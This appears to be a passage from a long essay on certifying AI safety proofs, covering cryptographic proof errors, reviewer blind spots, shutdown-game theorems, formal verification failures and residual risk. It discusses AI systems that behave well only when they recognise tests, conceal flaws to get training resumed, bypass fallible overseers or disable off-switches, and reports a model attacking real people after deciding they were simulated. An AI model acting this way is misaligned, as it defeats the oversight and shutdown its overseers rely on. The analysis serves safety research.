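About seven years later Shoup pointed out in *OAEP Reconsidered* that nobody had proved this. The published proof covered only attackers who stop requesting decryptions once they receive the target message. A realistic attacker could keep requesting them, for example for altered copies of the target. To show that decryptions don't help the attacker, the proof replaces the real decryption service with a simulation that has no key. The simulation looks up the random values the attacker used to build each message.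 For an altered copy of the target, it may need random values that the sender chose, which it could get only by solving the problem that is supposed to be hard.

Shoup also proved that no argument of the usual kind could close the gap for OAEP in general. But he sketched a proof for one version of RSA, using algebraic properties that an arbitrary cipher lacks. *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, by Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, extended the result to the other versions. The standard had been sound all along, though Shoup wrote that this was "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

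Someone who finds an error in a proof may not know at first how much it matters. Koblitz and Menezes list the possible outcomes. Somebody may repair the proof or prove something weaker. If no proof is possible, there may still be a convincing informal argument. At worst, a practical attack shows that the theorem is false. They recommend assuming the worst until someone finds out which outcome applies, and this is a sensible rule for a certifier too. If someone found a gap like Shoup's in the laboratory's theorem, the certifier would suspend the certificate at once and could restore it if a new proof appeared. The fatal flaw in OCB2 looked repairable to the people who found it, so waiting to see whether it was harmless would have been the wrong policy.

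### What "provable security" is worth

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised security proofs since 2004. Their first paper on the subject, *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and produces misleading papers.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, the theorist Oded Goldreich argues that mistakes in proofs are a reason to be more careful with proofs, not to give them up. Designers of secure systems need rigour more than anyone, he says, because the attack that does the damage is almost always one they did not expect. Testing covers the attacks that somebody thought of, while a proof can cover every attack the definition allows. Proofs also replace a complicated assumption, such as "this system is secure", with simpler and older ones that are easier to judge.

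By 2019 Koblitz and Menezes had conceded that proofs rule out whole classes of attack and force authors to be precise. They still disliked the word "proof", because outsiders take it to mean certainty and may see no point in examining something that is already proven. They also thought that cryptographers could not call proofs essential and then treat errors in them as unimportant.

Their table of ten major security claims with faulty proofs supports them. Seven of the ten proofs appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. In six cases, the paper explaining the error came at least seven years after the paper with the proof. The table can include only errors that somebody found, so it doesn't show how many remain, but the long delays are discouraging for a certifier who has a few months.

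A proof can also be correct without supporting the security claim drawn from it. In the blog essay *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a computer scientist who thinks Koblitz has a point recalls a colleague whose formula was supposed to express that an operating system leaked no secrets. The blogger proved that every function satisfies the formula, so satisfying it could not show that a system kept its secrets. The colleague was not embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula to prove.

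Proof assistants have strengthened Goldreich's side of the argument. Lean would have rejected the OCB2 proof, because the author would have had to show that the condition on positions held before using the first part. Koblitz and Menezes doubted in 2019 that automation would help much, partly because a computer-generated proof from 2006 had established less than the human proof it was said to reproduce. A kernel can't detect that kind of failure of faithfulness. If the laboratory's proof is in Lean and has passed several kernels, attackers will usually do better to examine its definitions and assumptions than its steps.

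### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose a result has a flaw, and each of n reviewers, working independently, would find it with probability q. The probability that they all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.3 and there are ten reviewers, this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. So if all ten find nothing, that seems to be good evidence that the result has no flaw, even though each reviewer would probably miss one.

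But the formula requires independence, and reviewers have a lot in common. They took similar courses, trust the same earlier theorems, and may put their questions to the same AI model. Suppose that one flaw in five is of a kind that none of them would notice. For the average reviewer's chance to stay at 0.3, each must find the other flaws with probability 0.375. The chance that all ten miss is then

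0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625¹⁰ ≈ 0.21.

That is about seven times the first figure, although each reviewer is as good as before. Even with a hundred reviewers, the chance of a miss would still be 20%, because they all share the blind spot. If ten reviewers only repeat the output of one AI model that finds 30% of flaws, the chance of a miss is 70%.

The people who examined OCB2 probably shared a blind spot of this sort. Earlier attackers concentrated on situations the proof did not cover, which is reasonable if one believes the proof. The later security argument for OCB2 did not expose the mistake either. Few people may have checked the step where the two halves of the proof met, even though fourteen years without a successful attack looked like the result of many independent attempts.

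The shared blind spot can have a large effect on a certifier's decision. Suppose a certifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the laboratory's result is flawed. If ten independent reviewers find nothing, that estimate should fall to about 0.7%, but if the reviewers share the blind spot, it should fall only to about 5%. A certifier therefore gains more from adding a reviewer with an unusual background than from adding one more like the others.

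### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers can already find real errors in published mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem described some transformations incorrectly. A former student had already noticed it, and the theorem still seems to be true. In other papers, the AI found counterexamples to the theorems themselves. AI models have also found soundness bugs in proof assistants, as an earlier section described.

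Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed. Researchers estimate how many errors AI reviewers miss by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does this with 74 papers from eight fields, including mathematics. A program picks out equations, definitions, theorems and proofs that could be altered, and the researchers checked by hand whether a sample of 40 planted errors were genuine. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) cites a detection rate of 71.6% for the best configuration in a University of Chicago group's test with planted errors. Three reviewers with that detection rate would all miss a flaw only about 2% of the time if they were independent, but AI models trained on much the same text are not.

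Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody knows by how much. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) avoids this problem by using 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. AI reviewers had great difficulty finding the known error in the original versions. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

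What reviewers find also depends on their instructions. *FLAWS* describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. An AI reviewer in a contest should therefore be asked to look for errors. It may then report problems that don't exist, so Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also run the twelve systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* on clean copies of the papers to count false alarms.

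A certifier also has reason for caution because the AI may have a stake in the outcome. The laboratory's own model may favour its developer, or may have aims that its successor would share and that resuming training would advance. Such a model could find a fatal flaw and not report it. Testing it on planted errors would not rule this out, since it might recognise them and report only those.

The usual reply is that people can check a flaw without trusting whoever found it. Castillo-Ramirez notes that if someone claims a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. So a certifier can consider flaws reported by any AI system, including one with a stake in the result, and give no weight to that system's failure to report any. This rule is good but covers only flaws that are easy to check. Scholze and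 Stix pointed to a precise step in Mochizuki's proof, and years later the two sides still disagree about it.

An AI system trying to block a sound result could also overwhelm the certifier with objections. Some might be correct but too minor to affect the main conclusion, so someone has to decide which objections matter. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used AI to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and most of the mistakes it found were minor and left the main conclusions intact.

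### Terms for a contest

A certifier could hold a public contest with a prize for breaking the laboratory's result. The contest's terms would determine whether the lack of a winner is evidence for the result.

Contestants would need the complete proof, the formal statement, every definition and the assumption register, which lists each assumption behind the result, the evidence for it and the person responsible for it. They should be free to publish their findings without the laboratory's permission. To challenge assumptions about training, they would also need access to the system or to records of how the laboratory trained it. Some of this material may be too dangerous or valuable to publish. The certifier would then have to limit access to a smaller group and disclose that it had done so, because fewer people would have tested those assumptions.

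A prize for finding a flaw has to be large enough to justify the search. Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 20% chance that the result is flawed and a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The chance of winning is then 6%. If the search takes two months and that time is worth $40,000, the prize must be at least $667,000 for the specialist to break even on average, and more if others might find the flaw first. Specialists have less reason to enter when a result looks sound, so a very convincing but false theorem might attract nobody. Paying several reviewers for their time, with a bonus for a confirmed flaw, would solve this. The money should come from a public body or a fund that the laboratory does not control.

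Restarting training is probably worth more to the laboratory than any prize, so it could pay a reviewer more than the prize to keep quiet about a flaw. This would be much harder if the contest were open to everyone, because the laboratory would have to pay every person who found the flaw and could not be sure who they were. The rules should also bar the laboratory's staff and their associates from winning. Otherwise, an author could leave a small error in the proof for a friend to find.

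A long time without a break is weaker evidence than it seems. OCB2's flaw went unnoticed for fourteen years, but two people found it fairly quickly once they read the right part of the proof closely. The certifier should therefore set a minimum amount of work as well as a closing date, and extend the contest if too few people enter.

Contestants who fail should publish what they tried. Otherwise outsiders can't tell a result that survived a hundred serious attacks from one that nobody read. Each report would list the definitions, steps and assumptions the contestant examined and the kinds of attack that failed. Together, the reports would show which parts nobody had examined, and the certifier could pay someone to examine them before the contest closed. For OCB2, such a record might have shown many attempts that relied on collecting enormous amounts of data and none that mixed one-block and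 two-block messages.

The last term is who decides whether a claimed flaw is real. A computer can decide this for some claims. If a contestant derives "False" from the theorem's assumptions in Lean, the kernels can confirm that nothing satisfies those assumptions, so the theorem is vacuous. If the contestant instead offers a robot that meets the laboratory's definition of "never resists shutdown" but disables its switch, the kernels can confirm that the robot meets the definition. People then only have to agree that disabling the switch is resistance, and they should agree quickly.

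Other claims need a panel that neither the laboratory nor the contestants choose, and the certifier should appoint it before anyone submits a flaw. The panel should have to publish its reasons and say whether the flaw affects the proof, the conclusion or neither, since a proof can be flawed even when its conclusion holds, as happened with RSA-OAEP. It also needs a deadline. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) mentions a 2004 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* that was retracted in 2023, 17 years after somebody discovered a counterexample to its main result. During a contest, the decision on whether to resume should wait until the panel has ruled on every serious claim, and a claim still undecided at the deadline should count against the laboratory.

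## Whether the assumptions hold of a real system

A theorem applies to a real system if its assumptions are close enough to true of that system. Proof assistants can't check this, and mathematicians have no special skill at judging it. A hostile reviewer may show that an assumption is false, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it is true.

When a theorem's assumption is slightly false, the resulting error can sometimes be calculated. Pythagoras's theorem assumes a flat surface, and the Earth's is curved. If a surveyor marks out a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 100 metres long, the theorem's answer for the third side is off by about three billionths of a metre. If those sides are 1,000 kilometres long, it is off by about three kilometres. The surveyor can calculate either error in advance using the formula for triangles on a sphere. Few alignment theorems come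 with a way to calculate such errors, so a certifier often can't tell how false an assumption can be before the conclusion fails.

### Four kinds of assumption

It helps to sort a theorem's assumptions by the evidence they need. The off-switch game has examples of each kind:

| Kind of assumption | Example from the off-switch game | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Resisting shutdown means disabling the switch | Agreement on how to classify example robots |
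| Idealisation | The game lasts one round | A second theorem that does without it |
| Measurable fact about the system | The robot's goal is the human's good | Tests of the trained system and inspection of its workings |
| Fact about people and surroundings | Someone is there to answer, and judges well | Records of how overseers and institutions behave |

A definition can be unfaithful, by leaving out something people care about, but it can't be false. People make an idealisation to keep the mathematics manageable, knowing it is false of every real system, so a certifier needs to know how much of the conclusion holds without it. The remaining assumptions may be true or false, and someone has to check which.

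A theorem becomes much easier to apply when somebody replaces an idealised assumption with a claim that researchers could test. For example, "the human is rational" might be replaced with "the human chooses wrongly at most once in twenty decisions".

### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. He distinguished an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, from a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. A proof can establish what an algorithm does on an abstract machine because people stipulate that machine's rules. Whether a real computer follows the same rules depends on its circuits and power supply, and people can learn that only by observation, which can support a general claim but never prove it.

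The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them protested in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had attacked a caricature of their work. The logician Jon Barwise treated the quarrel as one case of the older question of how mathematics applies to the physical world. Fetzer's argument applies equally to engineers who use a model to calculate whether a bridge will stand, but nobody thinks they should stop calculating.

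Those who replied this way accept Fetzer's distinction but deny that it matters much in practice. That depends on how closely the physical thing follows the model. Engineers design computer chips so that a slightly wrong voltage still counts as a clean 0 or 1, and manufacturers test each chip before selling it, so the abstract machine describes a laptop very well. Nobody designs a neural network's goals in this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network's behaviour scores well, and researchers then try to work out what goals, if any, the network has. The gap Fetzer described is therefore tiny for a sorting program but could be very wide for a theorem about an AI system's goals.

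A proof is useful even when the gap between its assumptions and the real system is wide. If the proof is valid and faithful and the system still does what the theorem excludes, then at least one assumption is false, and investigators know which assumptions to check.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

The off-switch theorem assumes that the human always chooses correctly. Take the robot from the first section, which gives probability 0.9 to U = +10 and probability 0.1 to U = −20. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever value U has. She permits a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

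0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e.

Acting without asking is still worth 7, so the robot defers only when the human's error rate e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 5.7, and a robot acting in her best interest will bypass her.

The 18% limit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it gives probability 0.99 to U = +10, it defers only when e is below about 2%, and at 0.999 the limit is about 0.2%. A more capable system will probably be more confident, which would lower the limit, and will probably propose actions that are harder for people to judge, which would raise the human's error rate.

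The robot's choice also depends on its own estimate of the overseers' error rate, e, and that estimate may be wrong. A certifier who measured a rate of 5% would still need evidence that the robot's estimate was not 30%.

The essay that relaxed three of the theorem's assumptions suggests asking the human about small steps, since people can judge a single action more reliably than a long plan with many branches. But small steps mean many questions, and each takes the human's time. With e at 5%, deferring is worth 8.45, a gain of 1.45 over acting, so the robot stops asking if the time a question takes is worth more than 1.45. A laboratory could make both assumptions look plausible separately by measuring errors on small steps and the time spent on questions on large ones.

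Ryan Carey described a worse failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), where the human is right and the robot's model of her is wrong. Suppose U is really −20, but the programmers made a mistake when they wrote down what the human might want, so the robot considers only +5 and +10 possible. Pressing the switch would not make sense at either value, so when the human presses it, the robot concludes that she did so by accident. It will draw the same conclusion however often she presses, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Carey argued that a shutdown guarantee should depend on something much smaller, such as one short module that engineers have verified, rather than on everything the robot believes about human values.

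### Nayebi's five objectives

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to make deference independent of the human's judgement. The first section mentioned its negative result about agents that maximise a single reward. Its positive results concern an agent with five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for waiting for the human's reply, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
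2. **Switch access.** It loses points if its move changes the probability that the off-switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points if its move changes a chosen set of other quantities, compared with doing nothing.
5. **The task.** It gets an ordinary reward between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower-weighted objective can't make up for a failure on a higher-weighted one. Suppose the weights are 16, 10, 8, 6 and 1, and B is 1. If the agent disables the switch and acts instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 16 = 32 points on deference. It gains nothing on switch access and at most 24 points elsewhere (16 for truthfulness, 6 for low impact and 2 for the task), so it waits.

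With weights like these, Nayebi's first theorem covers a one-round game in which neither side sees the whole situation. The agent's best strategy is always to wait for the human, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and to do the task as well as it can within those limits.

This theorem does not depend on the human's error rate. The agent waits because waiting carries the most weight in its objective, and it would wait even for a human who answered at random. Her errors do affect whether she ends up better off. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, since an agent can be corrigible and harmful, or beneficial and incorrigible. To prove benefit, Nayebi assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever, on her information, the action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown does no harm on average.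 The proof of deference therefore no longer requires a rational human, but the proof of benefit does.

### Imperfect training

Nayebi's second theorem allows for errors in training. It assumes that the agent maximises a learned version of the weighted sum, which differs from the intended sum by at most ε_model in any situation. It also assumes that the agent's strategy falls short of the best possible one by at most ε_ctrl. The probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or causes a side effect is then at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C depends on the gaps between the weights.

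For the weights above, C is 1.25 if the mildest side effect that counts scores −0.5 on the fourth objective. Even with perfect planning, to keep the probability of failure to 1%, the learned sum must never be wrong by more than 0.002 on a scale of about 66 points.

The theorem's guarantee that the agent will never disable the switch requires a limit on the largest error, but the paper's abstract describes objectives learned "to mean-squared error ε", which is an average. Suppose the learned sum is exactly right in all but one of ten million situations, and in that one it overstates the value of disabling the switch by 60 points. The mean-squared error is 0.00036, well below 0.002. The largest error is 60, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the agent will disable the switch in that situation. This might not matter if the situation were as rare in use as in training, but nobody can promise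 that, especially if someone is trying to bring the situation about.

The third theorem covers multi-round games and agents that create other agents, but its conditions are so strict that hardly any useful agent could meet them. The agent discounts the future, so a reward one round later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The theorem requires three margins, which measure how far apart the weights are, to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the rules for choosing weights make S more than 4.5 times the fourth weight. That margin can therefore be large enough only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ is below 0.1.

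So the theorem applies only to agents that give the next round less than a tenth of the weight they give the present one, and the round after that less than a hundredth. An AI system that carries out long tasks has to give later rounds much more weight than that.

The limit on the probability of failure also loosens as the game gets longer, and over ten rounds it includes a factor of more than a billion. Keeping that limit to 1% would require a combined error smaller than about a hundred-billionth of the weight on low impact. The theorem also covers gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. Even if the agent never fails in the ways listed above, the formula for ten rounds allows a probability of about 95% that control is almost entirely lost.

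None of this makes the theorem false, but a reader who sees in the abstract that the probability of a violation "is bounded" could easily suppose that the bound is small. The 2025 abstract also called the framework "implementable" and described the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation. But the February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

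### Measuring ε in a trained model

To use even the one-round theorem, a certifier needs a figure for ε. A laboratory that could calculate it exactly would have little need to learn the objectives from data, because finding ε_model means comparing the learned objectives with the intended ones in every situation. This comparison may be possible for deference, since an observer can usually see whether the agent waited. For truthfulness, somebody has to know whether each sentence is true, and for low impact, somebody has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Finding ε_ctrl requires knowing how well the best possible strategy would do.

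The certifier could instead count failures directly. If an agent passes 300 independent tests, the certifier can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. But then the evidence comes from the tests, and the theorem adds little. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

The second assumption is already doubtful for current models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the company's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a network's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each test transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the company offers little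 or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far to adjust the test results.

The adjustment could be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but disables its switch 5% of the time in situations it takes to be real. The failure rate in the tests will be 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in actual use. More tests of the same kind would only make the certifier more confident of the wrong figure.

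Developers are sometimes tempted to excuse bad behaviour in a test because the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026 the model Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

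If tests before deployment are unreliable, a certifier might rely on monitoring afterwards. Usually another AI model reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Nobody can reliably measure ε in such models, so a certificate based on Nayebi's theorems would lack its most important number.

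### A short proof with strong assumptions

The theorem sketched in Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* uses almost no mathematics. The first section described its AI, which wants to be shut down but has to break out of an inner box to reach the button, and listed the four assumptions the theorem needs. The only formal device is a list of numbers representing an AI, with one number for each capability. If the assumptions are granted, a one-sentence argument shows that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI.

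Conitzer presents this to show how many assumptions the safety argument relies on, not to reassure. One assumption is that any dangerous AI could break out of the box, whatever made it dangerous. For example, the box might contain puzzles about other people's beliefs, which an AI able to manipulate people could solve to get out. But an AI that is poor at these puzzles might still be dangerous in biology. A company might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the box and trying again.

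A certifier could check this proof in a minute but would learn almost nothing from it. The assumptions are at least in plain words, so an official or an engineer can dispute them. A long, difficult proof is not evidence that a theorem assumes less about the world. Nayebi's third theorem has corresponding weaknesses, but they are in the definitions of its constants, where only a reader who works through the algebra will find them.

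### Facts that the proofs left out

People can judge an assumption only if somebody has written it down. Several well-known failures came from facts that were missing from the proofs.

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that does not contradict the proof. The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message. The access point resends this message if it gets no answer, so an attacker can force a resend by blocking the answer. When the message arrived again, many phones reinstalled the same key and reset their packet counter to its starting value.

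The counter ensures that no two packets are encrypted the same way. A phone encrypts a packet P by combining it with a string K that depends on the key and the counter, which gives P ⊕ K. If the counter repeats, so does K, and an attacker who combines the two encrypted packets gets P₁ ⊕ P₂. Anyone who knows or can guess the first packet can then read the second. The key stayed secret, as had been proved, but the proof did not cover when a phone should install the key. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a more detailed model that included the counters, and proved that the corrected protocol resists the attack.

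Rounding has caused similar trouble for neural networks. Some programs, called verifiers, can prove that a network will give the same answer for every slightly altered version of an image. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found altered images that changed networks' answers after a verifier had ruled this out. The verifier had not accurately modelled how computers round numbers. For example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is exactly 1, but a computer using the common 64-bit format rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶ and gets 0. Such errors are normally harmless, but they matter when a network's scores for two answers are nearly equal. A group led by Dániel Zombori used the effect to build a network with a hidden trigger that a verifier missed.

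A dispute in 2026 concerned libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The library was already in use, and some of its programs are formally verified. *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a counter that could run past its maximum and return to zero, which repeats the one-time numbers used in encryption, much as KRACK did.

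Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that experience would lead one to expect such bugs. An older verified library, HACL*, has 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users found bugs in the connecting code more often. Bhargavan added that users also have to trust the compilers, proof tools and system libraries, and that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

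In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported three bugs in code from Cryspen, which it calls CE Labs. Two were errors in the specification of an encryption scheme. At one setting, for instance, the specification expanded a compressed 0 to 104 instead of 0. The program was correct, so it should have been impossible to complete a proof that it matched the specification. The third bug was a false lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit in a single bit. Nobody had noticed these errors because, by default, the software accepted the relevant parts without checking their proofs, although the documentation listed the part with the false lemma as fully verified. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), the firm had documented sixteen vulnerabilities across six of Cryspen's projects by April.

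The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The unchecked lemma is a failure of validity, which a certifier would catch by running the whole proof on another computer. The wrong specifications are failures of faithfulness, which a careful reader can find. The bugs in unverified code are failures of applicability, because the proofs covered one part of the product and people used all of it. An AI system could fail in the same way if a laboratory proved that its agent obeys every shutdown message it receives, but the unverified code that delivers the messages lost one.

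### Guaranteed-safe AI

One response to these failures is to model more of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI systems with three additional parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a calculated probability, that the system meets the specification within the model. Tegmark and Omohundro, whose argument about untrusted proof-writers was discussed earlier, take the same approach and would extend such proofs to drones, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI.

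Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs of this kind apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but those checks covered only faults in the program. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and in one analysis software accounted for about a fifth of the total risk, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of it.

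Dickson also argued that the necessary models are far out of reach. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a good model would need detailed starting measurements, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A customer who received a proof about a machine would also have to check that it was the machine they are using, which they have no way to do for an AI model used over the internet.

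Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. Others pointed out that the proposals often concern narrower properties than Dickson supposed. Proving that a DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires no model of the human body. Engineers could likewise try to prove that a chip stops working when its licence expires. Dickson answered the suggestion of weaker, probabilistic guarantees by saying that a 1% failure rate is of little use when an adversary is looking for the failures.

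Each side is persuasive about different cases. AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce since 2024, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected, but that does not provide a model of a human body or a society. Dickson's objections are therefore strongest against a theorem that an AI system will do no harm, because its specification would have to cover every way of harming people. They are much weaker against a theorem about a lock, a chip or a switch, because people designed these to follow simple rules and can take them apart and test them.

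This suggests preferring theorems that depend on the parts people build over theorems that depend on the goals a network has learned, which is close to what Carey recommended. A proof that a chip cuts off power on command would hold despite a large error in ε, and engineers know how to test its assumptions. It would not be enough by itself, because an AI system could do damage before anyone gave the command, or persuade people not to give it.

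### What the impossibility results rule out

Two papers from 2026 argue that certifying alignment is impossible. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) considers any procedure that takes an AI system and declares it aligned or not. The procedure is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three when alignment means good behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs, although it can be any two.

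Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine whether every possible program has it. Someone can still prove that a particular program has the property. For example, anyone can prove that a program that prints 0 and stops will never print 1. Today's language models have limited memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. For such systems, Agarwal relies on a result that checking neural networks is extremely slow in the worst case, though individual networks may still be easy to check.

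The other part of the argument is that a verifier that tries only finitely many inputs can't distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it didn't try. The paper's example is a system that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on give the same results for θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06, although only the first is aligned. This is a serious limit on testing from outside. But a verifier that can read the system's parameters can check θ directly, which is sound, complete and fast. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a certifier with access to the trained network, although reading a real network is far harder than reading one number.

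A certifier of a single result also doesn't need a complete method. An incomplete method will fail to certify some safe systems, which is frustrating for the laboratory but not dangerous, and the laboratory can design a system that is easier to verify. Agarwal gives a small example in which a sound but incomplete method certified a two-input network on up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe, and was inconclusive on larger parts. Such a certificate isn't misleading if it states the region it covers, but someone then has to keep the system inside that region.

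*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Even if a system is certifiably safe today, no general procedure can determine whether it will still be safe after its next change. Appointing a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need supervision too. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. A system could also accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, but it would then have to reject some safe improvements because their safety was hard to prove.

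Nayebi reaches a similar result for an agent whose objectives an attacker has overwritten. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also claims that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether an agent has zero probability of misbehaving within a set number of steps. As printed, this claim seems too strong. An agent might misbehave only when it guesses the solution to a difficult puzzle, so its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast procedure for checking agents would therefore also decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, and nobody has found a fast way to do that. Short trial runs can show that misbehaviour is rare but cannot rule it out.

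These papers rule out a universal test for alignment, and a permanent certificate for a system that can change in any way. They don't rule out a proof about one system, on stated inputs, for as long as the system stays the same. A certificate based on such a proof would have to specify the system's exact weights and the code around them, and the laboratory would need a new one after any further training. To cover the training itself, the laboratory would need a theorem about every system its training process could produce, and evidence that the real process met the theorem's assumptions.

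## How much risk remains after an argument has been certified

A certificate can be wrong even if everyone was careful. The certifier may have missed a bug, a loose definition or a false assumption, and the system may do what the theorem was supposed to rule out. An official deciding whether to restart training therefore needs some idea of how much risk remains after the argument has passed every check.

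Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. Write P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), because its writers calculate the risk on the supposition that their own reasoning is right. Suppose they put it at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe, the second term is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The first term is too small to matter, so the real risk is about 10,000 times the published figure. (Ord and colleagues' own example assumes a risk of one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, which gives about one in a million.)

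The chance that a certified argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The risk grows with the length of the argument. If each of 30 steps has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

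In general, a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The formula also doesn't forbid everything that might conceivably end the world. Nobody can name a way for dropping a pencil to cause a catastrophe, for example, so not dropping it looks just as risky. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example rises to about one in ten million.

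### The four claims together

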